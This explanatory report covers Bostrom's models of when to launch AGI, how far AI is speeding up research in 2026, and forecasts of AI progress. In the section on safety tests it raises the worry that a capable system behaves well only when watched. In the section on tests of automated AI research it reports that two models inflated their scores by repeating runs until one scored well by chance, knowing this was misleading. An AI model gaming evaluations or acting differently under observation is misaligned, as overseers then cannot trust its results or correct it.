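Bostrom expects a burst of rapid progress in safety research once AGI exists, because researchers will be able to test the real system and use it to help with their work. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will apply to AGI. He expects progress to slow as they solve the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 50% drops to 39% by the time AGI arrives and to 20% after a further 1.3 years. Another year of research would remove only about one percentage point of risk, and 2.5% of people would die during that year. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years. It would be about nine months if the starting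 risk were 20%, and five years if it were 95%.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten the five years before AGI as well. With a 50% starting risk, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, which means launching five years sooner but at a 26% risk instead of 20%. With an 80% starting risk, launching ahead of schedule is no longer worthwhile.

The argument for hurrying relies heavily on the burst of safety progress, and the rates are assumed rather than measured. If having AGI did little to speed up safety research, there would be much less reason to rush towards the pause. The model counts the research time lost by hurrying, but not any mistakes people make by rushing.

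The death rate could also change when AGI arrives. New weapons or a war might raise it, so more people would die during a pause. In the same scenario, doubling the death rate would shorten the best pause for a 20% starting risk from about nine months to under four. If better medicine instead cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause for a 50% starting risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

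### Letting safety tests decide

The models so far assume that people know how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's last model, people start by treating seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. They test the system each time research cuts its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing each test.

If the system took one of these tests straight away, a pass would lower the average risk estimate from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than to set a fixed date.

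Testing can lengthen or shorten the pause. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, where AGI already exists, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk.

Bostrom warns that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. The tests must also be hard to fool. In his model, a system with a 95% risk fails a test 95% of the time. But Carlsmith worries that a capable system could learn to behave well whenever its developers are watching, in which case the most dangerous systems might pass.

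Bostrom sums up the results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ship crosses the open sea quickly because the voyage is itself dangerous, but slows near the dock, where careful steering matters most. Similarly, he suggests moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to slow down before deploying it fully. He does not present this as a policy recommendation, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

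### Counting only people alive now

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced him on AI, but calls the recommendations in Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that readers will conclude that humanity should hurry, while Bostrom can deflect complaints by saying that he was only working out what one moral view, the person-affecting view, implies.

Other readers made the same complaint. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to study the parts separately. He also accepted that people may well quote the paper carelessly.

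One reader pointed out that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling humanity's survival on a slim chance of living for centuries. A 3% chance of success would have been enough under the go/no-go formula. If our ancestors had taken that gamble and lost, none of us would exist. This is a good reason not to decide the matter on the person-affecting view alone.

Haggstrom also thinks the paper ignores what people want. He doubts the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He believes developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent.

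Bostrom told a reader who raised a similar point that analysing the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision, just as a patient wants to know the odds before choosing surgery. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not address the demand for consent. A patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would also risk the lives of people who had refused. Someone could accept every number in the paper and still think that no company has the right to make that choice.

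### Does the threshold endorse a 97% risk?

Bostrom says it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". The threshold shows only that life expectancy would rise under the model's assumptions, and his later models add considerations that this one omits. But a model that includes discounting, better lives and moderate caution still favours launching immediately at a 50% risk if safety is not improving.

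One critic of the go/no-go model imagines that killing 97% of people would let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The model treats this as equivalent to a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of letting everyone live that long, because life expectancy is the same. Most people would find the massacre monstrous, but the gamble is arguably even worse, because survivors of the massacre could have children and carry on human culture.

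Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting a risky technology go ahead, even if the expected results are the same. The massacre would also produce extreme inequality between the survivors and everyone else. These distinctions are reasonable, but they show that life expectancy leaves out much of what matters.

The model also treats death as the worst possible result. Several readers objected that a failed launch could leave people in permanent servitude to an AI or to a dictator who controlled one. Allowing for outcomes worse than death would lower the acceptable risk. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the chance of misalignment could be higher than the chance of extinction.

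The acceptable risk is much lower when the future of humanity counts as well. An earlier model, in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), also weighed the risk of launching against the risks of waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

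### Children and grandchildren

An old person might gain from an early launch of superintelligence but prefer a later one for the sake of a grandchild. Bostrom accepts this, but notes that younger people also love their parents and grandparents, who can't wait as long. He thinks the two effects may roughly cancel out. Giving extra weight to the interests of the old also gives a little more weight to those of the people they love, which slightly favours waiting.

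This covers only relatives who are already alive. Many people also care about their unborn grandchildren and about humanity's survival after their own deaths, as Haggstrom says he does. Even a modest concern of this kind can justify a much longer wait. One reader recalculated the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%, and life expectancy is still about 1,000 years.

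### What if ageing is not cured?

The highest thresholds depend on superintelligence curing ageing and on nearly everyone receiving the cure. If only 10% of people received it and the rest still had 40 years left, the average remaining lifespan would be 176 years and the threshold would fall from 97% to 77%. If only 1% received it, the threshold would be about 25%, and the other 99% would be risking their lives for someone else's benefit.

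A delay in delivering the cure would matter much less. Bostrom's model makes the death rate fall as soon as the launch succeeds, although he notes that new treatments must go through long clinical trials. If the treatments took ten years to arrive, the threshold would still be about 96%.

Some readers thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. Bostrom agrees that it is somewhat arbitrary and says he chose it for illustration. In his fuller models, which include discounting and caution, even a lifespan of a billion years would not always justify an immediate launch.

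People might also live longer without superintelligence. Ordinary medical research could slow ageing, or people could use cryonics, which preserves a body at very low temperature in the hope that future doctors can revive it. One reader complained that the paper shows how a medical breakthrough would change the best launch date but never estimates how likely one is. This omission matters because a long wait would be much less harmful if such a breakthrough were likely.

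Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics or ageing research would justify waiting longer. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing cryonics methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. Ageing research has moved slowly, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to delay any pause until as late as possible, when such AI would already be available to help.

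## Whether AI is speeding up research so far

Bostrom hopes that AI short of superintelligence will speed up research on ageing. AI has already sped up research in a few other fields, most clearly in mathematics.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations could break down, meaning that a fluid that started out moving smoothly would reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* proved that the equations can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, spinning ever faster while its total energy stays finite.

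A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, their combined hours would equal about 440 years of full-time work by one person. Writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That fits Willison's estimate that the text the agents produced on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at public prices. A little over 40% of that text was for Navier–Stokes.

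People still made important decisions. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours, they moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also used a coding agent to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

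We cannot tell from the 88 hours how much sooner the answer arrived. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported on his blog. Without OpenAI's agents, the prize problem might have stayed open for only a few more months, though the rival effort also relied on AI.

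In November OpenAI claimed to have settled another long-standing problem, how fast a computer can multiply two very large matrices (tables of numbers). The obvious method takes about n³ steps for matrices with n rows and columns. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes the AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is 2.25.

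Such results can matter a great deal to theorists but very little to anyone else. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented a proof that an Anthropic model had produced and the two researchers had simplified and strengthened. Many researchers had assumed that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. One of the paper's results lowers the exponent to 1.9992, which would save less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers.

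Mathematics suits AI partly because a failed attempt wastes only computing time. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a human referee who spent a week on each would need almost 200 years to check them all. If the agents write their proofs in Lean, a computer can reject the bad ones almost immediately. Developers can use the same checks to train better models. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, but that is much easier than checking the proof. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes result.

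### Tests of automated AI research

Some AI research is almost as easy to check. In a contest called the nanoGPT speedrun, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, 77 records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024, and contestants credited AI systems with helping on four recent improvements. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to reduce the number of training steps instead. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no model invented a fundamentally new method.

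Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can invent new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and no internet access, to devise a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their results with a method from a recently published paper by human researchers, which neither AI had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

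Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. The figure rises to 35% if we ignore how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, even though their reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. Newer models that already knew the human method still didn't match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

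This was a demanding test because it compared the AI systems with a successful human project, and many human projects fail. The test covered only one method.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less precise task. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI and further credit for experiments. The papers' human authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

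The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nearly all of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. One planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Their own review tool rejected every draft, often for the same reasons as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

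The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, had also argued publicly that AI is a normal technology. But a second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and companies have since released better models.

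Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from tuning models towards measurable targets, agents could speed it up a lot without having any original ideas.

### Measurements inside AI companies

The companies' own figures show that agents now do a large amount of work. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers were running more experiments than ever, though they also had more computing power. People stepped in to help with more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures of activity.

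Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. The parts of a project that involve no coding still limit how fast it can progress.

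To gauge the resulting progress, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that the pace without AI was about 1.2 times the earlier one.

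Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The public evidence is mainly a set of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before at Anthropic but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one sudden jump.

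New techniques may also speed up progress, even if AI does none of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that scores rose two to three times faster for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, than for other models. Reasoning models probably explain only part of METR's result, because the earlier period METR used for comparison already included more than a year of them.

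If AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up researchers' work much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms. METR is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration, so algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

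Such reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. In newer data from METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), AI probably does speed programmers up. METR can no longer measure the effect well this way, because some programmers will not take part, or leave out certain tasks, if they might have to work without AI. The newer data therefore miss many of the tasks on which AI would help most, and METR (2026) considers its new estimate a likely lower bound.

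### Laboratory science and the wider economy

Outside AI and mathematics, there are impressive discoveries but few good measurements of the overall pace of research. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. A month later nobody knew what the system did. Finding out requires laboratory work, which agents cannot finish in a day.

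It is also unclear how much time the agents saved. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, calls the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team there. If he is right, people had already made the discovery.

The effect is even harder to find in the economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years.

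This is not strong evidence against a speed-up in research. Suppose new ideas add one percentage point a year to productivity growth, and AI doubles progress in the fields that supply a tenth of those ideas. Even if businesses used every new idea immediately, growth would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in a single year's figures. Some research, such as a theorem about fluids, may never add anything to output.

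Productivity can even fall while businesses adopt a new technology. If a firm with 100 workers moves five of them from serving customers to reorganising its work around AI, its output per worker drops by about 5% until the changes pay off. Something similar may have happened with computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s.

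Another possible explanation, besides a lag, is that AI is less useful than its test scores suggest. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. When they tried AI on Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, the best models scored 65% on average against the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. A business might save little time with such a system if somebody has to find and fix the problems in its work.

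### How AI could slow science

Checking is becoming a bottleneck in science too. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its previous two meetings. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 meeting had 1,665 submissions. If every paper needs three reviews and each reviewer can handle ten papers, the conference now needs about 500 reviewers instead of 240.

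Some of the extra papers probably contain real advances, since AI was so productive in the autumn. But *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (STOC 2027 program committee, 2026) says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee's new rules limit each person to five submissions and require an author of each paper to explain it in a video.

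Checking a proof in Lean can confirm that it is correct, but doesn't necessarily show anyone why it works. Mathematicians often need to understand a proof before they can use its ideas elsewhere. They can gain that understanding if somebody puts in the effort, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did when they simplified the proof from Anthropic's model. AI may help with that work too.

A flood of papers could do more harm in fields without automatic checks. Peer review was unreliable even before AI could write papers. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers would find it hard to catch misleading papers like those the agents wrote in Epoch AI's test, because they would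 have to notice what the papers had left out.

AI may also draw scientists towards the same subjects. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered about a 5% narrower range of topics, perhaps because AI works best where data are plentiful.

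AI may not have caused either difference, since successful scientists may adopt it sooner. Most of the papers also predate AI agents. If AI did triple scientists' output, a 5% narrower range of topics would be a small drawback by comparison, unless the neglected topics included the most important ones.

Disputes over credit could also discourage researchers from using AI. The Copenhagen team had shared its unpublished work with Claude, and Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool before OpenAI announced its proof. The New York Times reported in September that Anthropic says its biology team cannot see users' conversations with Claude. But Axios points out that the Navier–Stokes dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. Those who decide they cannot will lose much of the benefit, and may also become more secretive with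 colleagues.

### Acceleration or a stall?

Progress in AI had not stalled by late 2026. The mathematical results alone are hard to reconcile with a plateau, and METR's estimate suggests that progress at one leading company has sped up. AI's effect on technology at large could still stall, because neither laboratory science nor productivity growth has clearly changed pace yet.

It is also too early to say that the speed-up will last, as a true acceleration would. Cotra argues that AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace, because each improvement to algorithms is harder to find than the last. The acceleration would therefore gradually fade if AI models stopped improving, and strengthen only if they improved quickly enough. The feedback-loop models are meant to describe that second condition.

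Much depends on whether AI acquires the judgement that the agents in these tests lacked. If the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues were repeated and an agent produced a paper that the original authors would accept, that would be stronger evidence of such judgement than another rise in benchmark scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) adds that scores reveal faster progress only after it has already produced a more capable model. Since companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, the public may not learn of an acceleration until months after it begins.

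## What forecasters expect of the pace of AI progress

Most forecasters outside the AI companies expect AI to keep improving, but they disagree by decades about when it will match people at most kinds of work. In the past few years, most have underestimated AI's abilities. They have more accurately predicted its effect on the economy, which they expected to be small by now.

### Four ways to forecast AI

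An expert survey asks a large group of specialists when they think AI will reach a given level. A panel questions the same people repeatedly and includes short-term questions, so its organisers can find out who forecasts well. On a prediction platform such as Metaculus, anyone can post a probability, and the site combines the answers, then scores its users once the outcome is clear. A compute-based model, such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's comparison with the brain, estimates how much computing power AI needs for some kind of work and projects when companies will have that much.

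Surveys and panels measure what people believe, whereas a compute-based model shows what follows from its assumptions. Forecasting platforms have a long record that researchers can check. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though the forecasts were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. They looked hours to years ahead, so this record is weak evidence of how well people can predict AGI decades in advance.

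All these methods now give earlier dates than they did five years ago. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that prediction markets and compute-based models now put AGI in the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between methods strengthens the case for earlier dates. But the methods aren't fully independent, because people who answer surveys can also read the forecasts on Metaculus. Sarma and colleagues also warn that wording a question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same.

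### Surveys of AI researchers

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest in a series of surveys of people who have published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the series and did the earlier surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

In a 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the next survey, only 14 months later, the forecast brought that date forward to 2047 and gave a 10% chance that machines would reach this level by 2027.

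The researchers gave a much later date when asked about jobs. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116, 69 years after the date they forecast for machines doing every task better than people. In 2022 the gap was 104 years, with dates of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time it takes to put a technology to use. But respondents estimated when full automation would be possible, not when employers would adopt it. Since a job is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close. Perhaps people who think about particular jobs, such as nursing, notice obstacles that they overlook when they think about "every task". Quoting only 2047 or only 2116 gives a misleading picture of what AI researchers believe.

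AI Impacts points out that individual researchers also disagreed a great deal. Only about 15% of those invited took part in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts checked for bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but people who find the subject uninteresting may still have ignored the invitation.

According to Globaia's *How It Could Go*, the 1,580 researchers answered the survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the report until 2026. AI Impacts sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The answers predate nearly all progress in AI agents.

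### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, has surveyed the same group about AI since June 2025. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. It also includes 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate tournament forecasts, and about 1,400 members of the public.

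*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its panel expects large changes, but more slowly than the heads of AI companies do. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The paper finds no clear differences between economists, computer scientists and the other groups of experts, but individuals disagree widely. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from this disagreement, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

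One of the panel's main questions described three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030:

- With **slow** progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people.
- **Moderate** progress falls between the other two.
- With **rapid** progress, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

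The average expert's answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The institute first mistakenly reported these figures as the probabilities of the three scenarios.

### The flaw in the scenario question

The question asked what percentage of LEAP's own members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The answers are therefore forecasts of a vote rather than probabilities that each scenario will happen. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows why the difference matters.

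Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she should expect is

(0.23 × 90%) + (0.77 × 20%) = 36%.

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is 36%. Under absolute error, it would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Neither answer matches the 23% chance she actually gives rapid progress. Under the same assumptions, someone who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

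Most respondents probably didn't do this calculation. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster later admitted answering as if the question had asked for a probability. We therefore can't confidently convert the published figures into probabilities.

After critics raised the problem, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". It defended the question's design, arguing that researchers can check a forecast of a vote but have no objective way to decide whether progress was "rapid". It also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. titotal accepts both points but would also have asked for each person's own probabilities.

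Another critic, Yarrow Bouchard, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. It included household robots that can load a dishwasher, and respondents could not answer "none of these", so a future in which AI barely improved would count as "slow". However, some panellists thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, and it has since gone well beyond that scenario in mathematics.

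### What the panel expected in 2026

In a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel estimated when AGI would arrive. Under the survey's demanding definition, a system on general sale had to do better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. It also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as hiring people.

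The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The year 2050 is easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the overall chances are

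- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

AGI therefore becomes more likely than not some time between 2050 and 2065.

The same survey repeated a question from 2025 about AI's overall impact by 2040. On the scale it used, devised by Nate Silver, level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and level 10 is the rise of humans. Experts now put the chance of level 8 at 35%, level 9 at 24% and level 10 at 11%. Together, these give a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, up from 63% in 2025. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their expectations about twice as much as experts did.

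On the panel, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Most experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems but worse at forming meaningful relationships.

### Large advances with ordinary growth

Economic forecasts have changed much less than forecasts of what AI can do. The institute and its academic partners surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. After a decade, that would make the US economy about 5% larger than it would be at the usual 2%. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation reaches 2.5% growth in 2075.

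According to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, 61% of the economists in this survey expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. So most of them seem to doubt that better AI will quickly lead to much faster economic growth.

Forecasters also doubt that AI research will suddenly accelerate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20% and superforecasters at 8%. That last estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

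### Forecasts from late 2026

Some well-informed people now expect AGI much sooner than the panel did in the spring. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would exist before 2028, according to Digg. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

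The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has also moved its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

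The biggest reason Lifland and colleagues changed their minds was METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled. By METR's figures, the pace would have risen about 1.2-fold without AI, so AI's contribution is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7-fold. In August, even under the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model, the chance of this much acceleration by November was less than 4%.

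Several ways of projecting the new figure forward give results between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the projections depend on METR's estimate or on reports from Anthropic's staff. If total progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2-fold.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast in November, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040, still well before the dates in the researcher surveys.

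| Who and when | What they forecast | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| The same researchers | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI for non-physical work | 40% by 2050 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
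| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | Expected by 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

People who work at AI companies tend to expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff, but only 39% of US adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Staff see new models first, but people who expect a great deal from AI are also more likely to join an AI company.

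### The 2022 forecasts

The best early test of AI forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. By 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. The next table gives the probabilities that forecasters assigned to what happened in AI.

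| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

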